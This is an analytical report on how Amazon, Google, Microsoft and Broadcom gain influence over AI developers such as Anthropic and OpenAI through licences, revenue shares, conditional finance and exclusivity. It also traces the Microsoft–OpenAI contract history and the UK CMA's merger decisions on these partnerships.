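### Model licences, revenue shares and information

A model licence allows a supplier to use the developer's models. A modest licence lets it resell access to them, as Amazon does with Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. A broader one may let the supplier build the models into its own products or see how they work. More than one partnership in the FTC study gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology, sometimes with the right to test it or sell products based on it. Staff also found cases where the cloud company had direct access to the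 specifications of leading models and the methods the developers used to build and test them.

One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it learn to build generative AI models and become a significant competitor itself. Executives at one cloud company, however, agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. A licence can therefore help the supplier become a rival to the developer, or make the supplier depend on the developer for models it has stopped trying to build. The outcome depends partly on how long the licence runs and whether it covers future models.

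Revenue-sharing terms give the supplier a portion of what the developer earns. According to press reports that FTC staff cited, all three partnerships had such terms, and the terms covered revenue from the developer's own API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. The cloud company could therefore earn money from customers who bought nothing from it.

A cloud company also gains influence over an AI developer when it resells the developer's models through its marketplace. The cloud company bills the customers, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These marketplaces accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the fees that Anthropic paid to its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of the year. Anthropic sells through three rival clouds and also directly, so no cloud company controls all its customers. But any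 of them could make Claude harder to find, or promote its own models more heavily to the same buyers.

Nearly all of these ties also give the supplier information about the developer. FTC staff found that cloud companies received data on their partners' model performance, finances and future infrastructure needs. Some agreements let the two companies place engineers with each other or share training data. In 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies also gain "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". Google competes with Anthropic for many of the same business customers, so it can learn a good deal from what Anthropic charges on Google's platform.

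A supplier keeps what it has learned after the contract ends, so information is harder to take back than exclusivity or a board seat. The limits on using that information are usually confidentiality clauses, and an outsider can rarely tell whether the supplier's product team has followed them.

### Three concerns, and a dissent

FTC staff were concerned that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access to compute, and that the partnerships could make AI engineers harder for others to hire. They also thought that contracts and technical barriers could make it harder for a developer to change clouds or use several, and that cloud companies could use their partners' sensitive information to build competing products.

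The evidence for these concerns is uneven. On switching costs and sensitive information, staff had read clauses that plainly create the problem, even if nobody had yet exploited it. They were far more tentative about access to compute, writing that the partnerships "might affect the likelihood that a CSP partner would consider" limiting supply (a CSP is a cloud service provider).

Two commissioners rejected this part of the study. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), which Andrew Ferguson joined, Holyoak agreed that the study gave a more detailed view of these partnerships than anyone had had before, and wrote that it "leaves no doubt about the significant roles" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play in shaping AI markets. But she dissented from the whole chapter on the three concerns. She did not argue against them in detail and referred instead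 to a separate statement by Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair three days later.

Holyoak suggested investigating a different question, whether cloud companies' contracts with developers include conditions that restrict what the public can say or see. She thought this mattered because she believed some cloud companies had censored certain viewpoints.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it opened the inquiry, has not changed her mind. In November 2026, she said the suppliers' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The disagreement is mostly about what suppliers will do, since Holyoak did not dispute that the clauses exist. The study alone can't show how often a supplier would use them, because it covers only three partnerships over a short period.

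### Finance that arrives on conditions

The contracts Anthropic published in October 2026 let readers examine suppliers' promises of future money and the conditions on them, which the FTC covered only briefly. Zinner describes the terms for Amazon and Google, and Rijo describes those for Broadcom.

| Supplier | Money on offer | What releases it | The supplier's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion | Milestones for compute capacity, $5 billion at a time | Can recover older loans from money it owes Anthropic |
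| Google | Up to $20 billion, less up to $10 billion for shares bought at the public offering | Revenue targets, and conditions in some of Anthropic's compute contracts with other companies | Can defer money that depends on the revenue targets |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Rent due on equipment leased from Broadcom | Never pays out cash |

Amazon's next $5 billion investment in Anthropic depends on milestones in the two companies' own commercial agreements, so Anthropic can't unlock it by building capacity with Google. If the milestones count capacity that Amazon has delivered, a delay at Amazon's data centres would also delay the investment, leaving Anthropic short of both chips and cash.

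Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older Anthropic notes. Once they fall due, it can recover the debt by withholding money it owes Anthropic, a right known as set-off. This hardly matters while Anthropic is doing well, because the notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, which Cape Fear Advisors values at $152.8 billion at the offering price. Amazon would prefer repayment only if the shares lost about 96% of that value. Other lenders would then have to wait for their money while Amazon kept what it already held, and Anthropic would lose income from one of its biggest sales channels just when it was running out of cash.

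Google's revenue targets apply to Anthropic's sales over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says that it has always exceeded them, and it had drawn none of this money by the end of June 2026. The targets would restrict Anthropic's access to the money only in a bad year, when it would most need the money and other investors would be most nervous. A credit line like this can help a company grow faster but is poor insurance against a bad year. Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares at the public offering should have cut the remaining amount to about $10 billion.

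Broadcom's notes are the most restrictive of the three because Anthropic can't spend any of the $42 billion on another company's chips. If it moved work to Amazon or Nvidia, it would have to pay for that compute with other money and would get less use out of the credit line. Anthropic warned in its filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

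Broadcom's involvement goes well beyond that loan. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Broadcom supports the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the debt that gets repaid first. Broadcom therefore sells the chips, lends Anthropic money for rent on leased equipment and protects the lenders who pay for the equipment. These roles give it good reason to want Anthropic to keep using its technology, and considerable means to encourage that.

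OpenAI accepted a similar link between finance and supply. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter the two companies signed in February, covers the $35 billion that Amazon did not pay upfront. If the collaboration agreement between OpenAI and Amazon's cloud validly ends, Amazon no longer has to invest whatever remains of that sum. By leaving Amazon's cloud, OpenAI could therefore lose up to $35 billion of new capital as well as the compute.

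The timing also favours Amazon. Until OpenAI lists its shares, Amazon may buy any of the remaining shares at any time, at a price the companies fixed in February. It can therefore buy cheaply if OpenAI's value rises and wait if it falls. OpenAI can require the purchase only when it prepares to list or after an event whose description the companies blacked out, and only if certain conditions hold. In return, once those conditions hold, OpenAI can ask a court to make Amazon buy the shares, and Amazon's parent company guarantees the payment. The commitment lapses by the end of 2028.

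### What the developers held on to

Anthropic's strongest protections concern votes. Its seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Amazon could not take over Anthropic by buying stock, even if it doubled its stake and its shares could vote.

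Anthropic also buys from several suppliers and runs its work on four families of chips, so it can move some of that work if one supplier becomes difficult. This protects it better against shortages than against bills, because it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments wherever it runs its models. Outside funding also helps it resist pressure from suppliers. Epoch AI notes that investors lent $4.5 billion for Anthropic's TPUs without Broadcom's support, and the November share sale raised far more than all the money Amazon and Google had still promised.

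A supplier would also hurt its own financial results by deliberately depriving Anthropic of compute. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of gains on private investments, mostly from Anthropic, and Alphabet has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake.

These terms give Anthropic little control over who gets scarce chips first. Google has no vote at Anthropic, but it supplies at least $121.3 billion of compute, can hold back promised finance after a weak year, resells Claude for a fee and sells Gemini to many of the same customers. An ordinary voting stake of 13.4% would add little to this influence, particularly against founders with a majority. Anthropic told investors that cloud providers may favour other customers, including "competitors in which they have invested", and described the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully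 anticipate or mitigate".

A supplier's percentage of shares is therefore a poor measure of its influence. A better measure is what the developer would lose, and how soon, if the supplier used every right it has. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, but Anthropic would lose a great deal if Amazon's capacity arrived six months late.

### What the companies blacked out

US securities rules let a company leave information out of a published contract if it treats the information as private and considers it immaterial. Anthropic withheld the prices of its chip systems, the revenue targets tied to Google's money, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which loans turn into shares. These details largely determine how much power the clauses give a supplier, though they may be immaterial to someone deciding whether to buy Anthropic's stock.

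Google's influence through its revenue targets for Anthropic depends on how high they are. Targets at half of Anthropic's current sales would be a formality, but if they assume that sales will keep doubling, Google could stop paying after one disappointing year. Anthropic has said that it exceeded its targets in the past, which could be true in either case.

Amazon's letter with OpenAI leaves out even more. The companies blacked out the event that would force Amazon to invest, two conditions about their commercial agreements, and the definitions of "Material Breach" and "Specified Event". The "Specified Event" matters most, because Amazon no longer has to invest what remains if that event happens before OpenAI lists its shares and isn't reversed within a year of the listing. Anyone valuing the $35 billion must do so without knowing what the event is.

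## Checking whether the terms bind, with Microsoft and OpenAI as the test

A clause in a compute contract matters only if the supplier can hold the developer to it when the two want different things. We can test this by looking at times when the developer wanted to do something the clause forbade and checking whether it gave up, paid for permission or went ahead anyway. Microsoft and OpenAI offer the most evidence because their partnership is the longest-running of the large ones. They signed it in 2019 and have rewritten it five times since.

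A lawsuit and a regulator have made parts of the partnership's history public. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep the lab a non-profit (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft was also a defendant. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, including text messages between Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The documents are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his claims. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

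The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also read internal documents from both companies to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and found strong influence but not control. Its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the best source on disputes over compute, although it blacked out many of the key passages at the companies' request.

### How the terms changed

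OpenAI at first had to buy all its compute from Microsoft's Azure. In January 2025 Microsoft swapped part of that exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer it new compute orders before going to another provider. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology originally excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that equals or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks.

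| Term | 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying compute from others | Not allowed | Only what Microsoft declines, plus extra capacity mainly for research and training | Allowed, except to run the API | Allowed |
| Selling API access on other clouds | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed, except to US national security customers | Allowed, but products ship first on Azure |
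| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, to 2030, without AGI | Unchanged | Exclusive until AGI; runs to 2032 and covers later models | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways, until experts verify AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap |

### Exclusivity for a billion dollars

Before 2019 OpenAI could change suppliers when it got a better offer. It left Amazon's cloud for Azure in 2016, after Microsoft offered it $50 million of compute over three years. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives thought the cost was far too high, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

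The July 2019 deal ended that freedom. Microsoft invested $1 billion and got the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, along with a commercial licence to its technology. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella later testified nobody else had been willing to fund the lab. If so, OpenAI had little to bargain with. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked at how far the company trailed Google in training models.

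The 2019 contract made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising the partnership's output. In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more under a new contract that let OpenAI commercialise at least some of that output too, while Microsoft kept its exclusivity. Altman had not bargained hard, telling Microsoft's team during the talks that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet".

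The promise of more money influenced OpenAI as well. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that the goal people inside the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. Altman had told staff that OpenAI needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment.

One term from 2019 turned out to be very valuable because it let Microsoft approve or reject "Major Decisions", including changes to OpenAI's structure. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

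### The deal of 2023 and the boardroom crisis

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Microsoft invested another $10 billion under a contract that ran to 2030. The contract required Microsoft to build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy their capacity. These terms bound Microsoft too. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce compute from its own AI teams. He described this as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

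The two companies' interests soon diverged. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about a planned collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product on OpenAI's API without OpenAI's help. The CMA listed the episode among its evidence of Microsoft's influence, but it redacted too much for outsiders to be sure that Microsoft vetoed the collaboration. Microsoft seems to have been content with another deal OpenAI discussed at the time, to put ChatGPT features into Apple's devices.

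On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman. Microsoft had no board seat and got less than an hour's notice. Over the weekend it set up a new subsidiary, and on Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board brought him back and resigned. Microsoft estimated that hiring them all would cost roughly $25 billion. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

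Microsoft also commented on who should sit on that board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The CMA concluded that Microsoft was influential but did not drive events, though Altman might not have returned without its support.

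OpenAI's November 2023 leadership crisis is weak evidence about whether the contract's terms bind, because Microsoft's influence came mainly from its offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft's only formal gain was an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

### Did exclusivity leave OpenAI short of compute?

OpenAI was short of compute in early 2023. In January, Altman texted Nadella that "we are just so out of capacity". About two weeks later, he reported that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

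But it's hard to blame exclusivity for this shortage. ChatGPT was two months old, and few suppliers could have had enough chips ready for it. Anthropic also ran short in the third quarter of 2026, even though it buys from several suppliers.

The CMA's evidence is stronger. It found that control of OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. The CMA relied partly on Microsoft's own documents, including a strategy paper that senior managers prepared in August 2023. It blacked out the details of what Microsoft did.

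OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. In December 2023 it told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, let alone control. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI had a reason to play down its dependence in 2023, when the CMA had just opened an inquiry. By the time of the later account, the companies were reworking their compute terms, which gave OpenAI a reason to stress that dependence.

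ChatGPT subscribers take the argument further in a proposed class action, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). They allege that Microsoft used the exclusive deal to restrict a competitor's compute, and that this inflated ChatGPT's prices to 100 to 200 times those of rivals during a price war in February 2025. Microsoft replied that any harm to subscribers was indirect and speculative. The judge gave no sign in April of how he would rule (Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The subscribers would have to show that OpenAI could have found more compute elsewhere and that it would have passed the savings on.

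Exclusivity probably hurt OpenAI most in the second half of 2024, when Microsoft gave up a number of data-centre sites it had planned to lease. Some of them went to Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. For several months OpenAI could buy compute only from Microsoft, which had decided not to build everything OpenAI wanted.

### Why Microsoft stopped building

Nadella gave his reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast in late 2025. Microsoft had been increasing training capacity for OpenAI about tenfold every 18 months, and he "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company". He expected that any developer that grew large enough would eventually run its own infrastructure, which would leave Microsoft with data centres built for a customer it no longer had. He wanted sites in many countries, to serve customers whose data must stay in their region. Nvidia was also releasing new chips so quickly that a huge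 purchase of one generation would soon have been outdated.

His interviewer Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that this decision would leave Microsoft with roughly 3 gigawatts less capacity. Before the pause, his firm had forecast that Microsoft would have 12 to 13 gigawatts by 2028, and afterwards it expected about 9.5. Patel objected that Microsoft could have built the capacity anyway and used it for its own products. Nadella replied that he wanted to build in different places and at a steadier pace.

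The objection looks stronger in hindsight. In 2026 Nadella told Stratechery, a technology newsletter, that Microsoft was "supply-constrained" and was turning away smaller AI labs that wanted to rent chips. In *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, he still denied having underinvested and called the choice not to depend on one model company "the fundamental decision".

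These reasons matter for judging the contract because a supplier that no longer wants all of a developer's business gives up little by letting the developer buy elsewhere.

### First refusal and Stargate, January 2025

By late 2024 OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was willing to build, and it had found others who would build it. On 21 January 2025 it announced Stargate, a new company that planned to invest an initial $100 billion in data centres for OpenAI, with money from SoftBank, Oracle and others. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft was exclusive, so it needed Microsoft's permission.

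Microsoft (2025) announced the new terms the same day. OpenAI could build extra capacity, mainly for research and training, and could buy new capacity from others if Microsoft declined to supply it. In return, OpenAI made a large new Azure commitment, and its API stayed exclusive to Azure. The CMA noted that the change had "important limitations", some of which it redacted, but thought the change reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft.

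A right of first refusal still favours the supplier that holds it, because a rival might spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI and then lose the order to Microsoft. But a company trying to build less won't use the right often. According to SemiAnalysis, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale, SB Energy, Amazon and Google all signed large compute contracts with OpenAI in 2025.

### The veto and its price, October 2025

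Microsoft's old right to approve major decisions became crucial when OpenAI tried to replace its capped-profit company, which limited what investors could earn, with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A SoftBank-led investment depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. A Microsoft executive testified that the change needed Microsoft's approval, even though he said Microsoft had "zero voting rights".

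Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated OpenAI's value at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The final deal implied a value of $500 billion.

OpenAI (2025) announced the terms on 28 October. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence now ran to 2032, and its returns were no longer capped. OpenAI got its new structure and the SoftBank money, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Six days later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business.

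The agreement also weakened the AGI clause, which had given OpenAI leverage over Microsoft. Under the old terms, OpenAI's board could have declared that the company had reached AGI and cut Microsoft off from later models. After October, an independent panel had to verify any declaration, and Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products even if the panel verified AGI. But its right to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

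OpenAI agreed to these terms in exchange for Microsoft's consent, because it could not work around Microsoft's veto before its deadline. Microsoft did not take OpenAI to court or withhold compute to get them.

### OpenAI moves first, April 2026

The restriction on the API lasted longest. On the podcast, Patel asked Nadella whether OpenAI could train a model with another company, such as Salesforce, and run it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella said that, with a few exceptions such as the US government, a custom deal like that would have to run on Azure.

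In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, its platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. The arrangement came with Amazon's investment in OpenAI. The October terms let OpenAI run non-API products on any cloud, so it could have argued that Frontier was one. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Microsoft suggested it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

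Two months later Microsoft gave up the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it could sell all its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's licence was no longer exclusive. Its payments to Microsoft would now run to 2030 whatever progress its technology made, which removed the last of the AGI conditions on that money. (According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, it had been up to Microsoft to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI's October announcement contradicts this and is the better source.)

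In exchange, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explains. The companies have not disclosed how much that was worth.

OpenAI probably gained more than Microsoft. The Information reported that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are now capped at $38 billion. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers* cites a PitchBook estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion, which implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid $108 billion to $135 billion. Both ranges depend on forecasts of OpenAI's revenue to 2030, so they could be far off. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day.

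### Was Microsoft's hold weak or strong?

On one reading, Microsoft's hold on OpenAI was always weak, because a leading developer can find other backers. OpenAI had another investor waiting in each of the last three negotiations (SoftBank and Oracle, then SoftBank again, then Amazon), and Microsoft loosened its terms each time. In 2026 Microsoft tolerated a deal that looked like a breach of the contract as Nadella described it.

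The other reading is that Microsoft's hold was strong while it mattered. OpenAI bought its cloud computing only from Microsoft for five and a half years, during which it went from a research lab to the maker of ChatGPT. Microsoft turned about $13.8 billion into a stake worth nearly ten times as much. It no longer has exclusivity, but OpenAI still brought it $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

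The evidence favours the second reading up to 2024. After that, OpenAI's growing strength is hard to separate from Microsoft's wish to build less. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply compute when it no longer wanted all the work, so that concession is weak evidence of whether it could have kept the right. The API clause is better evidence of Microsoft's weakness, because Microsoft valued the clause and still lost it within months of OpenAI's deal with Amazon. Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's structure held up best, because no other supplier could give OpenAI the consent it needed.

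OpenAI remains exposed to Microsoft. In a 2026 document for investors, it warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended their partnership, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. A spokesperson called the warning a standard legal disclosure.

This one partnership shows that a developer can buy its way out of exclusivity, and roughly what it pays. It doesn't show how fast OpenAI would have grown with a free choice of suppliers. Nor does it show whether a court would have enforced the clauses, because the companies settled every dispute by negotiation. OpenAI also had the most popular AI product in the world, so its experience is a poor guide for developers with less bargaining power.

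Anthropic avoided much of this by taking money and compute from both Amazon and Google early on, so it has had no exclusive supplier to buy out. When it needed more compute in May 2026, it could add another supplier, and Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* mentions its deal to use SpaceX's largest data centre. But its minimum commitments to three cloud companies now constrain it in a different way.

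## Deciding whether a partnership is a merger

Under merger law, a competition authority can block a deal or attach conditions if it shows that the deal is likely to weaken competition. It does not have to wait for harm or prove misconduct. It can use these powers on a compute partnership only if the partnership counts as a merger. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the UK's CMA decided five cases about AI developers and the large technology companies backing them. It found a merger in only one, where Microsoft had hired a developer's staff instead of buying the company, and it let that deal stand.

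### What an authority asks, and in what order

Under UK law the CMA has four questions to settle:

1. Is there a business to acquire? The business can be part of a company's activities, even a team of employees with their know-how. Equipment or a few separate hires are "bare assets" and don't count.
2. Has someone gained control of that business, or more control than before?
3. Is the deal big enough? In 2024 the target needed UK turnover of more than £70 million. Failing that, the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share.
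4. Is the deal likely to lessen competition substantially?

If a deal fails the business, control or size test, the CMA has no jurisdiction and does not assess the deal's effect on competition. The CMA's deadline is normally four months after the deal takes effect or the important facts become public, whichever is later.

UK law recognises three levels of control. A controlling interest is legal control, normally through a majority of the votes. De facto control is the ability to decide a company's policy without such a majority. Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to sway that policy but not decide it. Policy here means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

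Influence can come from votes, board seats or a commercial relationship such as supply or lending. The CMA looks at how the relationship works in practice as well as at the contract. A lender can have influence, for example, if it could threaten to withdraw its loan unless the borrower changes its plans.

A move from one level of control to a higher one counts as a new merger, but an increase in influence within the same level does not. Material influence is a very wide level. It covers both a minority shareholder whose views carry some weight and a company's only supplier of something essential, as long as that supplier can't dictate the company's policy.

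### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then took him back. It suspected that Microsoft's part in his return showed a new level of control. It worried that if Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it could keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud companies and makers of office software. OpenAI was also becoming an important customer for AI compute, so other suppliers could suffer if Microsoft kept OpenAI's business for itself.

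The CMA started from the position that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. Microsoft agreed, which probably did it little harm. The deadline for reviewing the events of 2019 had long passed, so the CMA only had to decide whether Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control.

The CMA had not investigated Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about the new $10 billion agreement, and the CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft's level of influence over OpenAI had not changed. Microsoft's investment thus grew from $1 billion to $13 billion without creating a merger that the CMA thought it could review.

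The evidence on funding and governance was mixed. Microsoft was the largest investor but had few formal rights. Its earlier contracts had let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never did. Internal documents nonetheless showed that Microsoft had used its position as the main funder to exert "considerable influence" on OpenAI's commercial policy. Later events weakened that position. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and got a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. Its board also grew from four members to ten in about a year, and most of the ten were independent.

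OpenAI told the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA classed the right behind this leverage, whose name it redacted, as a type of financial investor protection, although it thought Microsoft's use of it was consistent with a high degree of influence. The right was apparently the veto that Microsoft used to its advantage in the October 2025 negotiations, so the label "investor protection" understated the influence it gave Microsoft.

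Compute was the strongest evidence of influence. The CMA decided that Microsoft could use its supply of compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI, even after January 2025, when OpenAI gained some freedom to buy elsewhere. But the CMA relied on that freedom in concluding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

Microsoft had exclusive licences to most of OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent for some commercial plans. OpenAI still chose its own research and models, and sometimes competed with Microsoft. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's business customers. In May 2024 it added ChatGPT features that worked with Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive.

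The November 2023 crisis prompted the inquiry but mattered less than expected. The board dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, and Microsoft barely spoke to the directors afterwards. OpenAI's own executives and staff organised much of the pressure to reinstate him.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not determine OpenAI's policy. Microsoft's level of control had therefore not changed since 2019, so there was no merger to review. The CMA had not examined whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership.

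OpenAI's large contracts with Oracle and Amazon since then support the finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI in 2025. They are much weaker evidence about 2023, when OpenAI could buy compute only from Microsoft and had no other investor of comparable size. The CMA ruled on the partnership "in its current form", six weeks after the companies had loosened its terms.

The law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* suggests that some of the changes may have been a response to the investigation. The formal inquiry opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day, according to the case timeline in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The CMA had spent the previous 15 months working out whether it could open one, and during that time both companies had a reason to make OpenAI look independent.

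### The other four UK decisions

| Deal | Decided | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but no substantial harm to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Too small, so the CMA left influence undecided |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence, and turnover too low |
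| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no move to de facto control |

The Mistral case was the easiest. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that could become a stake of less than 1% in Mistral, a French developer. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a compute contract could amount to control if it makes the developer so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can influence the developer's commercial policy. Signs of this include exclusivity and terms that restrict how the developer sells its technology. Microsoft's contract covered a fairly modest share of Mistral's compute, and Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and others and did not need Microsoft's consent for its plans.

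Amazon's stake in Anthropic was a harder case. Amazon had invested $4 billion, was Anthropic's main cloud provider and had the right to advise its managers on important business issues. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) accepts that such rights could contribute to material influence. But the CMA never decided whether Amazon had that influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%.

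Anthropic would now be too big to avoid review that way. The turnover threshold rose to £100 million in January 2025, but Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in autumn 2026, so it would exceed the threshold if about 0.2% of its sales were in the UK. Parliament has also added a threshold that can be met even if the two companies don't compete. One company must have £350 million of UK turnover and supply a third of some product, and the other must have a link to the UK.

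Two months after the Amazon decision, the CMA did decide on influence in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), and found that Google had none over Anthropic. Google could convert its loans only into non-voting shares, and neither its supply of compute nor its right to sell Claude was exclusive. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic fell below the turnover threshold in this case too.

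Google also had consultation rights much like Amazon's, in a side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, the CMA learned of those rights only in April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon. The four-month deadline constrains the CMA less here than in the OpenAI case because it doesn't start while the important facts are secret, but the CMA still couldn't investigate the rights before it learned of them.

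### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Inflection still existed, owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

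Microsoft argued that it had bought nothing that merger law covers, because each employee had made an individual choice, the offers did not depend on a minimum number accepting, and companies often hire from each other. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) applies a UK Supreme Court test of whether the buyer got more than it could have by acquiring the same people and assets separately on the open market. The CMA thought Microsoft had, because it got a team with shared know-how, established projects and a habit of working together, ready to continue immediately on Microsoft's products. The CMA considered the team and its know-how enough to count as a business even without the licence.

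The deal still had to be big enough to qualify, and Inflection's UK turnover was too low. The CMA instead measured share of supply by counting UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It included ChatGPT visits in Microsoft's total, reasoning that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That gave Microsoft and Inflection a combined share of 60% to 70%, of which Inflection contributed at most 5%.

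Material influence can have consequences even when an authority can't review the deal that created it. The CMA treated OpenAI as part of Microsoft so that it could review another deal, while it was still deciding whether it could review the OpenAI partnership itself.

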